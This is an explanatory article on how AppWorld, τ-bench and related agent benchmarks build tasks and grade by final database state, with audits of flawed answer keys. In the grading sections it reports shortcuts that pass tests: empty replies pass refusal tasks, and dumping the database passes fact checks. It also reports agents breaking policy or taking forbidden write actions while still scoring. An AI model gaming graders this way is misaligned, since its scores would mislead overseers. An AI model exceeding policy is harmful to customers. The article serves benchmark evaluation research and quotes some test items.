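# Benchmarks for tool-using AI agents in simulated apps: how AppWorld and similar tests work and what their scores measure

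## What a simulated-app test of an agent consists of

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare AI systems. Benchmarks for tool-using agents measure how well a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) can operate software on a person's behalf. Some do this with simulated apps, such as a shop, an airline's booking system, email and payments. The model gets a request from a simulated person and works on it through the apps' functions. When it stops, a program checks whether the right records changed. The main examples are AppWorld and the τ-bench family. τ-bench simulates customer-service conversations. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) count nine connected apps, 457 tools and 750 tasks in AppWorld in their survey of the field, *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*.

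A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an *agent* when it acts in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and choosing the next action. The *scaffold* is the program that prompts the model, runs the actions it writes and returns the results. The tools are *APIs*, functions that let a program operate an app, for example by listing a customer's orders or sending an email. The *state* is all the data in the simulated apps' databases at a given moment.

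### One request from start to finish

Suppose a customer wants to return a shirt and buy the same one a size larger. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) provides the code and rules for a simulated online shop where an agent can handle this request. The shop has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, all invented.

The task writer first writes an instruction for the *simulated user*, a customer played by a second language model. The instruction gives the customer a name, a postcode, a goal and often a mood. For example, the instruction for Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle, ends with "You are in debt and sad today, but very brief." The agent never sees this instruction. It is given a *policy document* containing the shop's rules, the documentation for 15 APIs, and the customer's messages.

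The customer begins by asking to exchange a shirt for a larger one. The policy requires the agent to identify the customer by email address or by name and postcode, so the agent asks for these details and then calls `find_user_id_by_email` with the email address, which returns a customer number. The agent then makes further calls to fetch the customer's profile, the order that contains the shirt, and the list of the shirt's variants, where each size and colour has its own item number, price and availability. These calls are *read actions*, which fetch information without changing the state.

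The shop has an API for returns and one for exchanges but none for purchases, so the agent has to notice that the customer's two wishes must be combined into a single exchange. If it takes the customer literally and files the return first, the order's status changes to "return requested", and the exchange function accepts only orders whose status is "delivered". No other API undoes a return, so the customer gets a refund but no shirt. Yao and colleagues report a similar error in which a GPT-4o agent, asked to exchange both a keyboard and a thermostat from one order, exchanged only one of them. Because each order allows only one exchange, the agent could not then exchange the other.

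The policy also requires the agent to list the details and wait for an explicit yes. The agent then takes the only *write action* of the episode, a call that changes the state. The call specifies the order, the old item, the new item and a payment method for the price difference. An ordinary Python function checks that the order exists and has arrived, that it contains the shirt, that the new item is an available variant of the same product, and that the payment method belongs to this customer. If a check fails, the agent gets a message such as "Error: payment method not found" and nothing changes. If all pass, the function records "exchange requested" in the order, along with both item numbers and the price difference.

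Once the agent has reported back and the simulated user has nothing more to ask, the user sends a stop signal that ends the episode. In the original experiments, an attempt also ended after 30 agent actions. A program then compares the shop's database with the one that the correct exchange would have produced. If the user asked for a fact, such as an amount of money, the program also searches the agent's messages for it. This is called *final-state grading* because it judges an attempt by the state it leaves behind, regardless of the steps taken, so an agent that looked up three wrong shirts along the way can still pass. An episode scores 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise, and the benchmark's headline score is the average over all tasks.

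Xu and colleagues write the loop down in general form. At step t the agent either finishes with an answer or calls a tool dₜ with inputs uₜ. Running the call in the current state sₜ produces feedback fₜ and a new state:

(fₜ, sₜ₊₁) ← Exec(dₜ, uₜ; sₜ)

A read action leaves the state unchanged, so sₜ₊₁ equals sₜ. The agent never sees sₜ itself and chooses each step from its past calls and their feedback, so *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) models such worlds as partially observable. For example, an agent that never looks up a shirt can't know whether the shop stocks it in large.

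### One call at a time, or a program

In the shirt episode the agent used *function calling*. At each step the model writes a small structured object, usually in JSON format, that names a function and its inputs. The scaffold runs the function and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Alternatively, the model can write a short program that calls many functions, loops over their results and keeps only what it needs. The model reads nothing until the program has finished. AppWorld's tasks call for this sort of coding. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) argued early for this approach because one action containing a loop can apply the same sequence of tools to every input, while function calling needs a separate action for each.

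Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, a page of documentation for developers, gives the example of checking whether 20 employees kept to their budgets. If the model makes one call at a time, it needs 20 rounds and has to read thousands of expense lines. A script makes the same 20 look-ups and returns a few lines about the people who overspent. A script would add almost nothing in the shirt episode, since nearly every step depends on the customer's reply or the previous result. Anthropic's measurements are consistent with this. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, calling tools from code left the scores unchanged and raised the cost by about 8 percent. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, accuracy was also unchanged, but the billed input fell by about 38 percent.

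In other tests, the choice of format changes the score, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with using tools. A score in this field therefore always reflects the scaffold as well as the model. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the same 309 function-calling items in both formats. Eleven did as well or better with code, and GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 72.2 to 82.8 percent. GPT-4o fell from 81.9 to 55.0 percent because, in longer scripts, it wrote the two characters `\n` where a line break belonged, and the scripts crashed.

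### Why earlier tests could not tell whether a task was done

Those 309 items come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, or BFCL, whose basic method checks only the call that a model writes. The model gets a request and some function descriptions, and a program compares the model's call with a correct one. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, do this by parsing the call into a syntax tree, a diagram of its grammatical structure. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) explains that this allows harmless differences in formatting to pass, while inputs of the wrong type fail.

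No app has to exist behind the function, which makes the method easy to run and to extend to thousands of functions but also limits what it can test. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) reports that no call in BFCL's single-turn categories uses the output of another. The shirt exchange needs an item number that the agent can get only by looking up the product. A matcher can confirm that an exchange call is well formed once somebody supplies the number, but it cannot show whether an agent would have found the number or would have filed a return first. Patel and colleagues added a test of chained calls, but models writing code had to work out the intermediate values from their own knowledge, which they can do for arithmetic but not for a stranger's order number.

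By 2025, Patil and colleagues found that the leading models excelled at single-turn calls, and BFCL had added multi-step parts in which the state matters. Its older categories may no longer rank models sensibly. In the JSON runs of Patel and colleagues, a 2024 version of GPT-4o scored almost ten points above GPT-5.6 Sol, from 2026. Each score has a margin of error of four to five points, and the paper warns against relying on any single model's result, but the order is odd for a measure of how well a model completes tasks.

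ToolBench used real services instead. In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2024) collected 16,464 APIs from the online marketplace RapidAPI and had ChatGPT write requests that involved them. The services' responses changed over time and a request could have endless valid solutions, so the researchers did not set fixed correct answers. They used ChatGPT as an *LLM judge*, a language model that reads the transcript and decides whether the agent succeeded. In their own check, the judge agreed with human annotators on 87.1 percent of pass verdicts.

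Within months, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *StableToolBench* that they could not reproduce the published pass rates and that only 44.4 percent of calls to the APIs still succeeded. The judging was also flawed, because a task that the judge labelled unsolvable counted as a pass. Guo and colleagues ran one GPT-3.5 model on 200 tasks with two search strategies, one simple and one more elaborate. In the first run of each, the judge marked 19 answers as solved for the simple strategy and 17 for the elaborate one, yet the pass rates were 33.0 and 50.5 percent. The judge had labelled 23 tasks unsolvable when grading the simple strategy and 68 of the same 200 when grading the elaborate one, so most of the apparent gain came from inconsistent judgments about which tasks could be solved.

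To depend less on live services, StableToolBench first looks for a stored reply to the same call, then tries the real API, and if both fail, has GPT-4 make up a reply from the documentation. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) extended this approach with a model trained to imitate more than 7,000 real APIs. According to Yao and colleagues, ToolEmu also uses a language model to simulate tools, to expose the safety risks of agents that misuse them.

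Imitated API replies let a test run, but they leave no database that a program can check afterwards. A stored reply depends only on the API and its inputs, so looking up the shirt order would return "delivered" both before and after the exchange. A model that invents replies may or may not stay consistent with the exchange. In both cases, a person or a model has to judge the result by reading the transcript.

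### What simulation buys and what it costs

Simulated apps with a working database let the builder start every attempt from the same state and inspect the state it ends in. The program resets the shop by reloading the original data. In τ-bench the same call in the same state always has the same effect, so attempts at the same task differ only because of what the agent and the simulated user write. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with one model to find faulty tasks, which a real shop would not allow. Real interfaces also keep changing, and *LiveMCPBench* (2025) gives this as the reason most tool-use benchmarks simulate their APIs. Li and colleagues add cost, safety and privacy as reasons to simulate. An agent under test will eventually send the wrong email or pay the wrong person, but in a simulation nobody receives the email and no money moves.

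The simulated store is simpler than a real one. Yao and colleagues made its databases, APIs and rules as simple as they could, to keep the parts consistent with one another and make tasks easier to write. In the shirt example, the exchange function changes only the order's record. It doesn't reduce the stock of large shirts or change a gift card's balance, and the simulation has no lost parcels. The customer also couldn't exchange the shirt for a jacket, because the rules forbid exchanges between product types.

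The simulated customer is also simpler than a real one. Yao and colleagues tested each instruction on a GPT-4 agent and rewrote it until they were certain that only one final database could satisfy it, whereas real customers often haven't made up their minds when they write to a shop. A builder could restore some of this complexity with more work, but Li and colleagues point out that hand-built environments take a great deal of labour and still cover few situations. They also find that researchers have well-established ways to check whether a simulated environment works correctly, but have done much less work on how closely it matches the real thing.

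A completed task therefore shows only that the agent left the right record in this shop, with this customer and this scaffold. An agent that scores 80 percent did so in four out of five tasks. What can we infer from that score about the agent, and about how it would deal with a real shop and a customer whose wishes nobody wrote down in advance?

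## How AppWorld builds its apps, people and tasks

An AppWorld agent works for a simulated private person, the *supervisor*, and uses that person's accounts and passwords. The supervisor states everything they want in one opening request, so nearly all of the difficulty lies in the apps. The agent can choose among 457 APIs, compared with 15 in τ-bench's shop. Harsh Trivedi and colleagues published the benchmark in 2024, and three of them later worked on a version in which the agent can ask questions. The paper on that version, *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), also explains how the original tasks were created.

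### Nine apps and about a hundred people

The nine apps imitate well-known products. They include Amazon for shopping, Gmail for email, Spotify for music, Venmo for payments between people, Splitwise for shared expenses, Todoist for to-do lists and SimpleNote for notes. A phone app holds contacts, text messages and alarms, and a file system app stores documents. According to *ProST* (2025), a paper on training small language models with the benchmark, the data represent around 100 people and fill 101 database tables with about 370,000 rows.

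The builders also wrote 1,780 automatic tests for the simulator itself that run 98 percent of its code. Those tests can catch a shop function that doesn't do what its programmer intended, but they can't catch differences between the simulated shop and the real Amazon.

*TabAgent* (2026) gives an average of about 50 APIs per app and a total of 1,470 inputs, each with a fixed type such as text or number. Nearly every paper on AppWorld gives the total as 457 APIs, but Chen and colleagues write "over 475". They added one API, for messaging the supervisor, but don't explain the rest of the difference. They may have swapped two digits.

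Some of AppWorld's fictitious people are relatives or roommates (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). A supervisor can therefore write "my brother" or "my coworkers" and leave the agent to look up who that is in the phone's contacts. In one task that Chen and colleagues adapted, the supervisor's brother wants some things from Amazon and has already sent the money on Venmo. The agent needs information from more than one app to identify the brother, find his payment, order the goods for delivery to the supervisor's home address and add a thank-you comment to the payment.

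### What an agent gets from the two helper apps

At the start the agent has the request, the supervisor's name, email address and phone number, and a page or two of general instructions. An agent that writes code doesn't get the manual for all 457 APIs. It looks up what it needs in a helper app called *ApiDocs*, which has three functions:

- `show_app_descriptions` lists the apps with a sentence about each.
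- `show_api_descriptions` lists the APIs of one app with a line about each.
- `show_api_doc` returns the full entry for one API.

The entry for Spotify's login, which Chen and colleagues print in their appendix, lists two required text inputs, a username and a password. It also specifies the reply, which is an access token if the login works and an error message if it fails. The agent has to include the token in later calls involving the account.

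The other helper app, *Supervisor*, stores each person's profile, addresses, payment cards and the password for each app. The agent also uses it to end the task, by calling `complete_task`. If the request was a question, the agent includes the answer in this call. It can also report that it has failed.

Chen and colleagues tested an agent limited to function calling. The model first sees one-line descriptions of the APIs and is told to list any it might need, even if it is unsure. The scaffold then gives it a set of functions to call. The model presumably can't call an API later if it overlooked it at the start, so it has to guess what the task will require before it has seen any of the supervisor's data.

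The general instructions also help the agent. *Pushing the Limits of LLM Tool Calling via Experiential Knowledge Integration* (2026) and *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) print the same worked example from their prompts. In it, an agent needs a Spotify password, uses ApiDocs to list the available apps, notices Supervisor, reads the entry for `show_account_passwords`, and calls it to get a list of passwords. An agent that has read this example doesn't have to discover how to log in.

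Other instructions define terms and set the format of answers. In the prompt that *ProST* reproduces, "yesterday" runs from midnight to midnight, "file system" always means the app rather than the computer running the code, and the answer to a question must be a bare name or number, written as "10" rather than "ten". Because many APIs return results one page at a time, the agent must also keep requesting pages until one comes back empty. If a scaffold left these rules out, an agent could do sensible work and still get the wrong answer, so an AppWorld score depends partly on how well the instructions are written.

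### How one template becomes three tasks

Each AppWorld task belongs to a *scenario*, a template from which a program makes three variants. Chen and colleagues give the example "Buy me {color} shirt in {size} size on Amazon", where the colour and size can vary. The program consists of Setup, Evaluation and Solution.

**Setup** creates the agent's starting state. It picks one of the fictitious people as supervisor, fills the gaps in the template, copies the base database and edits the copy as the task requires. For the shirt task, it might make sure the shop has the right colour and size in stock.

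**Evaluation** holds the tests, which compare the database before and after the attempt. They check that every change the task called for was made, and no others. For the shirt, they would look for a new order with the right item. As in τ-bench, the steps the agent took to place the order don't matter. If the agent also ordered a pair of socks, the attempt would fail because of *collateral damage*, a change that the task did not call for.

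The **Solution** is a program that carries out the task through the apps' APIs. The builders run it from the starting state and check that all the tests pass, which shows that there is at least one way to complete the task. The tests might still reject another correct method or accept a wrong result. If the person who wrote the task misread their own instruction, the Solution and the tests can contain the same mistake.

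Chen and colleagues write a task compactly as

T = (I, S₀, E)

where I is the instruction in words, S₀ the starting state and E the evaluation function. The scenario's template supplies I, Setup supplies S₀ and Evaluation supplies E. The Solution isn't part of the task, and the agent under test never sees it.

Building tasks this way is slow. Chen and colleagues needed about six hours to design, write and check each change to an existing task. To get more training data, *ProST* collected many different solutions to existing tasks rather than creating new ones, because making and validating new tasks needs support from the environment that is hard to set up. Templates let builders produce more tasks from the same work, but the three variants of a scenario test much the same thing.

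### One task from template to code

One AppWorld question is "What is the title of the most-liked song in my Spotify playlists". The template, data and code that follow are illustrations, not AppWorld's own.

Suppose the template allows either "most-liked" or "least-liked". Setup picks a supervisor, here called Maria, chooses "most-liked" and edits her playlists so that no two songs tie for first place. Maria has seven playlists, and Spotify returns five per page. One Evaluation test compares the agent's answer with the right title, and another checks that Maria's data are otherwise unchanged. The Solution finds the title and passes both tests.

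The agent might then write this program:

```python
# Look up Maria's login details and log in
accounts = apis.supervisor.show_account_passwords()
password = next(a["password"] for a in accounts
                if a["account_name"] == "spotify")
email = apis.supervisor.show_profile()["email"]
token = apis.spotify.login(username=email,
                           password=password)["access_token"]

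# Collect the songs from every page of playlists
song_ids = set()
page = 0
while True:
    playlists = apis.spotify.show_playlist_library(
        access_token=token, page_index=page)
    if not playlists:
        break
    for playlist in playlists:
        song_ids.update(playlist["song_ids"])
    page += 1

# Look up each song and keep the one with the most likes
songs = [apis.spotify.show_song(song_id=s) for s in song_ids]
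favourite = max(songs, key=lambda s: s["like_count"])
apis.supervisor.complete_task(answer=favourite["title"])
```

Almost every line needs a result from an earlier one. The password and email address produce the token, the token opens the playlists, the playlists contain the song numbers, and only the song records show how many likes each song has. An early error can block every later step. Lin and colleagues describe an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 that made the same failed attempt at this question 30 times.

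Other errors produce no message. If the agent reads only the first page, it misses two of Maria's seven playlists. The program still runs and returns a title, but the answer is wrong if the most-liked song is in one of those two. The Berkeley leaderboard's basic check of single calls would not catch this error.

An agent rarely writes the whole program at once. The standard prompt tells it to write a small piece, look at the output and continue, and the Python session keeps the variables between pieces. Researchers set their own limit on the number of rounds. *ProST* allowed a single agent 50, and *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 100 in its main test.

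If Maria's playlists contain 60 different songs, the program makes 67 calls to only six different APIs. Real tasks also call a few APIs many times. In the easier of AppWorld's two test sets, *TabAgent* reports an average of 8.2 different APIs and 42.5 calls per task, or about five calls per API. The longest task in the harder set takes 649 calls. AppWorld suits agents that write code because its tasks require so many calls.

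### Training tasks, test tasks and the missing eighteen

Trivedi and colleagues divided the tasks into four sets. Developers can use the *train* and *dev* (development) sets to build and tune an agent, and they report its scores on *test-normal* and *test-challenge*. The numbers in the original paper differ from those in the version that researchers can download:

| Set | Tasks in the original paper | Tasks in the download | Scenarios in the download |
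|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 105 | 90 | 30 |
| Dev | 60 | 57 | 19 |
| Test-normal | 168 | 168 | 56 |
| Test-challenge | 417 | 417 | 139 |
| Total | 750 | 732 | 244 |

This explains most of the disagreement between papers. The 750 tasks that Xu and colleagues count are those of the original paper. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) states the difference for the two smaller sets, as does a footnote in *ProST*. The missing 18 tasks make up six scenarios, which fits the 244 templates in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025). Pu and colleagues count 735 tasks, which is the total with the smaller train set and the larger dev set. None of these papers gives a reason for the missing tasks. Both test sets are complete, so developers have less material to train on but report scores for the same tasks.

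The train and dev tasks come with solutions that show which APIs each task uses. *ToolSearcher* (2026), a study of how agents select tools, uses these solutions to grade an agent's selection on the 147 available tasks. The test-normal tasks have no such record of the APIs used, because a task can have several valid solutions that use different APIs. For these tasks, the researchers ran code with the selected tools and checked whether it completed the task.

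Test-challenge requires Amazon and Gmail, which no task in the other three sets uses, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2025). Its tasks are also longer, with an average of 2.0 apps and 10.5 different APIs, compared with 1.5 apps and 8.2 APIs in test-normal. A single task can span six apps.

Trivedi and colleagues meant the new apps to test whether an agent can handle software it hasn't been trained on. They do test this for agents trained on AppWorld's own tasks. But all nine apps are equally new to a general-purpose model that hasn't been trained on any of them, so for that model test-challenge is mainly a set of longer tasks. Its training text will have covered Amazon, but it still has to look up which inputs the simulated shop's functions take. Even for a trained agent, a lower score on test-challenge doesn't by itself prove trouble with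 unfamiliar apps, because the longer tasks could explain some of the drop.

### Task and scenario goal completion

*Task goal completion*, or TGC, is the share of tasks in which every test of the final state passes. With N tasks,

TGC = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[every test of task i passes]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that orders the right shirt to the wrong address gets nothing for the task. Lin and colleagues also report the average share of tests passed, which gives credit for partial success. On 50 tasks from test-normal, their basic agent with Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 51 percent of the tests on average and completed 32 percent of the tasks. Part of the higher figure may come cheaply, since an agent that does nothing at all passes any test for unwanted changes.

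*Scenario goal completion*, or SGC, is the share of scenarios in which the agent completes every variant. With M scenarios of three tasks each,

SGC = (1/M) × Σⱼ 1[all three tasks of scenario j are complete]

SGC can never exceed TGC, and the gap between them depends on how the failed tasks are spread across scenarios. An agent that completes 90 percent of the tasks also has an SGC of 90 percent if it fails all three tasks in each scenario where it fails any. If every failed task is in a different scenario, its SGC is only 70 percent, because one failed task is enough to fail the whole scenario.

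The gap between TGC and SGC can be large. *AppWorld Challenge*, a leaderboard page at Princeton University, lists an agent based on a 2024 GPT-4o model with a TGC of 30.2 percent and an SGC of 13.0 percent on test-challenge. Those percentages correspond to 126 completed tasks and 18 completed scenarios. The 18 scenarios contain 54 tasks, so the other 72 successes, more than half, were in scenarios where the agent failed at least one similar task.

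SGC doesn't show why an agent completed one variant of a task but failed another. The three variants have similar instructions but different supervisors and data. One supervisor's playlists may fit on a single page while another's fill three, so an agent that reads only the first page will complete the first task every time and may fail the second every time. A language model also makes different choices from one attempt to the next, so it might fail a variant that it completed earlier. Researchers have to run the identical task several times to distinguish these causes.

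### A supervisor who cannot be asked

In the original tasks, the supervisor gives the agent one instruction and sends nothing further. The *ProST* prompt tells the agent to decide everything itself and not to ask anyone for clarification or confirmation, and the agent has no API for asking. Chen and colleagues formalize this by adding K, the set of facts that only the user knows, to the description of a task. K is empty in the original AppWorld because everything the agent needs is in the instruction or the apps.

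AppWorld has no simulated customer, so its failures are easier to attribute to the agent than those in τ-bench, where a customer's confusing answers can also cause a failure. But this leaves out a good part of an assistant's job, which is asking for clarification. If the supervisor bought two shirts last week, an agent told to "return the shirt I bought last week" would need to ask which one. An original AppWorld task has to avoid such a request or include the detail that settles it.

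The design also gives no credit for some sensible behaviour. Since every task has a working Solution, an agent does best to assume there is a way and keep looking. It can give up, but *ProST* counts that as a failure like any other. A human assistant who found that an item's price had doubled would probably check before buying it, but an AppWorld agent has to buy it to pass and gets no credit for noticing the increase.

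Other people's messages are also fixed in advance. In one task that Chen and colleagues adapted, the supervisor has asked friends and coworkers for music recommendations, and the agent has to find their replies, which are already in the phone and Gmail apps when the task starts.

Chen and colleagues modified 34 scenarios from test-challenge to include problems that only the supervisor could resolve. They removed details from instructions, made some requests impossible as stated, and gave the agent a way to message the supervisor.

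## Grading by final state, and what audits of the grades found

AppWorld and τ-bench both grade an attempt by comparing databases. AppWorld's tests describe the changes a task calls for and pass any final database that fits, while τ-bench accepts only one final database per task.

### AppWorld's tests for changes and collateral damage

Suppose a supervisor writes "Send my roommate $20 on Venmo for the groceries." This task and its tests are an illustration. The Evaluation program might check that

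- Venmo has exactly one new payment
- the payment went from the supervisor to the roommate
- the amount was $20
- nothing else changed except the balances of the accounts involved.

The last check catches collateral damage and the others cover the required changes. Let S₀ be the starting state, S_T the final state and Δ the set of all differences between them. If R stands for the tests of required changes and A for the differences that the task allows, an attempt passes when

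R(S₀, S_T) = 1 and Δ ⊆ A

The agent may find the roommate in the phone's contacts or in old Venmo payments, pay from the Venmo balance or a card, and write any note it likes. All these routes pass if the test writer anticipated them. If the writer forgot that a card could fund the payment, a card payment might count as collateral damage, and a correct attempt would fail. If the writer left out the check on the amount, a payment of $200 would pass.

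### τ-bench's single correct database

τ-bench began with two *domains*, or simulated businesses: the shop, with 115 tasks, and an airline, with 50. The airline's agent books, changes and cancels flights under a policy full of restrictions. For example, a customer can pay for a booking with at most one travel certificate, one credit card and three gift cards. τ²-bench later added a telecom company, and τ³-bench added a bank.

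Each task consists of the instruction for the simulated user, a list of the write actions that a correct agent would take, and a list of any facts that the agent should tell the customer. The grading program carries out the listed actions on a fresh copy of the database to get the expected result. It then calculates

r = r_action × r_output

Here r_action is 1 if the agent's final database is identical to the expected one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain every listed fact. Otherwise each is 0.

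Mei Davis, the customer who is in debt and sad, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's rules don't allow her to do both with the same order. Her instruction tells the simulated user to choose whichever saves more money, but also to find out how much each would save. The agent has to look up the prices and work out that the return would save her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. The task therefore lists one write action, the return of the bottle, and two facts, "54.04" and "41.64". Four possible attempts would score as follows:

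| What the agent does | r_action | r_output | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets Mei's consent, returns the bottle and states both amounts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gets her consent and returns the bottle, but states only the refund | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exchanges the bed and chair and states both amounts | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Returns the bottle without asking for consent and states both amounts | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last attempt passes even though it skips the confirmation the policy requires. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and call r = 1 possibly necessary but not sufficient for success.

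The search for facts is also crude. An agent that returned the bottle but mixed up the two amounts would pass because both numbers appear in its messages, while one that rounded them to $54 and $42 would fail.

### Broken rules that leave no trace

An agent can break other rules without affecting the final database. For example, telling one customer what another has ordered breaches privacy but involves only read actions. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a study of τ²-bench's airline tasks by Rabinovich and colleagues, who found that 8 to 17 percent of write actions broke the policy even though the final database was correct.

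AppWorld's tests have the same limitation, but its agents have fewer such rules to break because they get no policy document. An agent that read all of the supervisor's private messages to find one phone number would still pass.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) combines checks of the final database with checks of the agent's calls and replies. Its 555 tasks cover nine areas of business, such as retail, travel and customer support. A task can prohibit certain functions, and an agent that tries to call one fails even if the app rejects the call. A task can also prohibit calls that contain another customer's identifiers.

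The benchmark still needs the database check. In one attempt, an agent processed a $15.50 checkout twice. Its reply was fine and it had called the right functions in the right order, but the customer ended up with 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

Banerjee and colleagues tested 16 systems on tasks with prohibitions. The systems avoided everything forbidden in 91.2 percent of attempts but met all of the task's requirements in only 66.8 percent, so some attempts failed without breaking any prohibition.

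Grading by individual calls may fail an agent that gets the right result through a function the task writer didn't expect. Final-state grading was meant to avoid this.

### An agent that does nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that sends only empty replies passes 38 percent of τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35 percent. In the tasks that the empty agent passes, the customer asks for something that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, but refusing and saying nothing both leave the database unchanged. About 6 percent of the shop tasks are of this kind.

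Zhu and colleagues found a second shortcut in the search for facts. In 2 percent of airline tasks and 3.6 percent of retail tasks, the required fact is text copied from the database, so an agent would pass if it sent the customer the whole database.

Their *Agentic Benchmark Checklist* treats two properties of a benchmark separately. A task is valid if agents can solve it when they have the ability under test and can't otherwise. A grade is valid if it is positive exactly when the agent did the task. For graders that compare states, the checklist has three requirements:

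- The grader accepts every state that a successful agent could reach.
- It checks the records that should stay the same as well as those that should change.
- The correct state is complex enough that an agent can't reach it by a random or trivial action.

τ-bench meets the requirement about unchanged records because it compares whole databases. Its refusal tasks don't meet the one about trivial actions. A single expected database also can't cover every successful outcome if a task has more than one.

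Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten well-known benchmarks. Seven had invalid tasks, seven had invalid grades, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. AppWorld wasn't one of the ten. All of its tasks require a change or an answer, so an agent that did nothing would complete none of them.

The 38 percent is a useful baseline for airline scores. An agent that scores 60 percent has passed 30 of the 50 tasks. If 19 of those were refusals, it passed only 11 of the other 31.

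Agents that do act can still fail refusal tasks. In Im's experiments on τ²-bench, agents without extra safeguards took a write action that the task ruled out in 58 of 300 airline attempts. If τ²-bench has the same 19 refusal tasks, that is about half of the attempts at them, so refusing correctly was evidently hard for these agents. But on these tasks the grader gives the same credit to an agent that understood the policy and to one that crashed.

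### Wrong answer keys

In *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Amazon reviewed every τ-bench task by hand and described answer keys that break the benchmark's own rules. For example, the shop allows a customer to exchange an item only for a different variant, but the key for one task exchanged item 8069050545 for itself. An agent that followed the policy couldn't match the final database state that the key produced.

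In one airline task, the answer key included sending a $150 certificate to a customer whose flight was delayed. The airline's policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the reservation, which this customer didn't want to do. An agent therefore failed if it correctly withheld the certificate, and could pass if it broke the policy.

Another answer key listed flights booked under the wrong passengers' names. In three more tasks the key contained no changes, which rewards an agent for doing nothing, but Cuadron and colleagues think the agent should have cancelled a reservation, changed some flights or booked a new ticket.

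Some answer keys were correct but too narrow. In one task, a customer named Ivan Smith books a flight that includes free baggage. The key accepted only a booking with no bags, so an agent that added three free bags failed. The corrected key accepts both. In another task, with three passengers, the corrected key accepts zero, three, six or nine bags in total. These corrections bring τ-bench closer to AppWorld's approach, but someone still has to list each acceptable outcome.

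Cuadron and colleagues also found that 31 of 50 airline customers' instructions and 53 of 115 retail customers' instructions were too vague. For example, a customer with two credit cards on file asks to pay with "the credit card," but the answer key accepts only one of them. An agent that picks a card at random passes half the time, which adds noise to the score.

Some of their corrections don't affect grades. For example, they removed two flight searches and a calculation from one airline answer key, but none of these actions changes the database. Other corrections are debatable, such as replacing one flight change with a cancellation and a new booking because they considered a direct change of airport "brittle".

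Cuadron and colleagues estimate that the errors limited scores to about 70 percent in the airline domain and 92 percent in retail. They published the corrected tasks as *τ-bench Verified* and ran three models on both versions, three times each:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, Verified | Retail, original | Retail, Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
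| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

Correcting the answer key moved GPT-5 from last place to first on the airline tasks. The original order meant little, since a six-point gap is about nine attempts out of 150. But GPT-5 gained 34 points and Qwen3-Thinking only 9, so the errors had hidden a large difference between these models, possibly because GPT-5 followed the policy more often and lost points wherever the answer key violated it.

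Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page of its Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as flawed. The flaws include wrong answer keys, answer keys that contradict the policy, vague instructions, and requests for dates that have already passed. The page links to *SABER*, so it may not be a fully independent audit. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives results for the other 26 tasks.

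The leaderboard lists 13 agents for each version. Scores range from 21 to 59 percent on the full set, with an average of about 44 percent, and from 32 to 83 percent on the clean set, with an average of about 62 percent. If the same agents were tested on both sets, they passed about a quarter of their attempts at the flawed tasks.

Removing flawed tasks can also inflate scores. People tend to look for errors first in tasks that strong agents keep failing, so a task that agents wrongly pass, perhaps because the key misses a forbidden step, is more likely to stay in the clean set. A set of 26 tasks is so small that each task is worth almost four percentage points.

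Neither *SABER* nor Princeton's list covers AppWorld, so these audits don't show how many errors its tests contain.

### Final-state grading compared with an LLM judge

A business that uses an agent has no answer key for its customers' requests, so it may have a language model judge the transcripts. Im tested whether such a judge gives the same results as final-state grading. Two agents, based on GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, attempted 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench. Each agent attempted each task 12 times, three times under each of four safeguard settings, which made 2,160 attempts across both agents. GPT-4.1-mini then judged every transcript twice, without the answer key or the policy document.

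The judge gave the same verdict both times in 98.2 percent of cases, but agreed with τ²-bench's own grade in only 56.2 percent. It passed 929 of the 1,007 attempts that τ²-bench failed, and failed only 17 that τ²-bench passed. Those counts mean that it passed about 96 percent of all attempts, so its two verdicts on the same attempt would rarely differ.

To find out which grader was right, Im and a colleague from the same company each labelled 120 attempts by whether the agent had handled the request correctly. They worked without seeing the answer key or any automatic verdict, then settled their disagreements. Im weighted the results to represent all 2,160 attempts. Final-state grading matched the human labels 81.8 percent of the time, and the judge matched them 58.4 percent of the time. Passing every attempt would have matched them 56.8 percent of the time.

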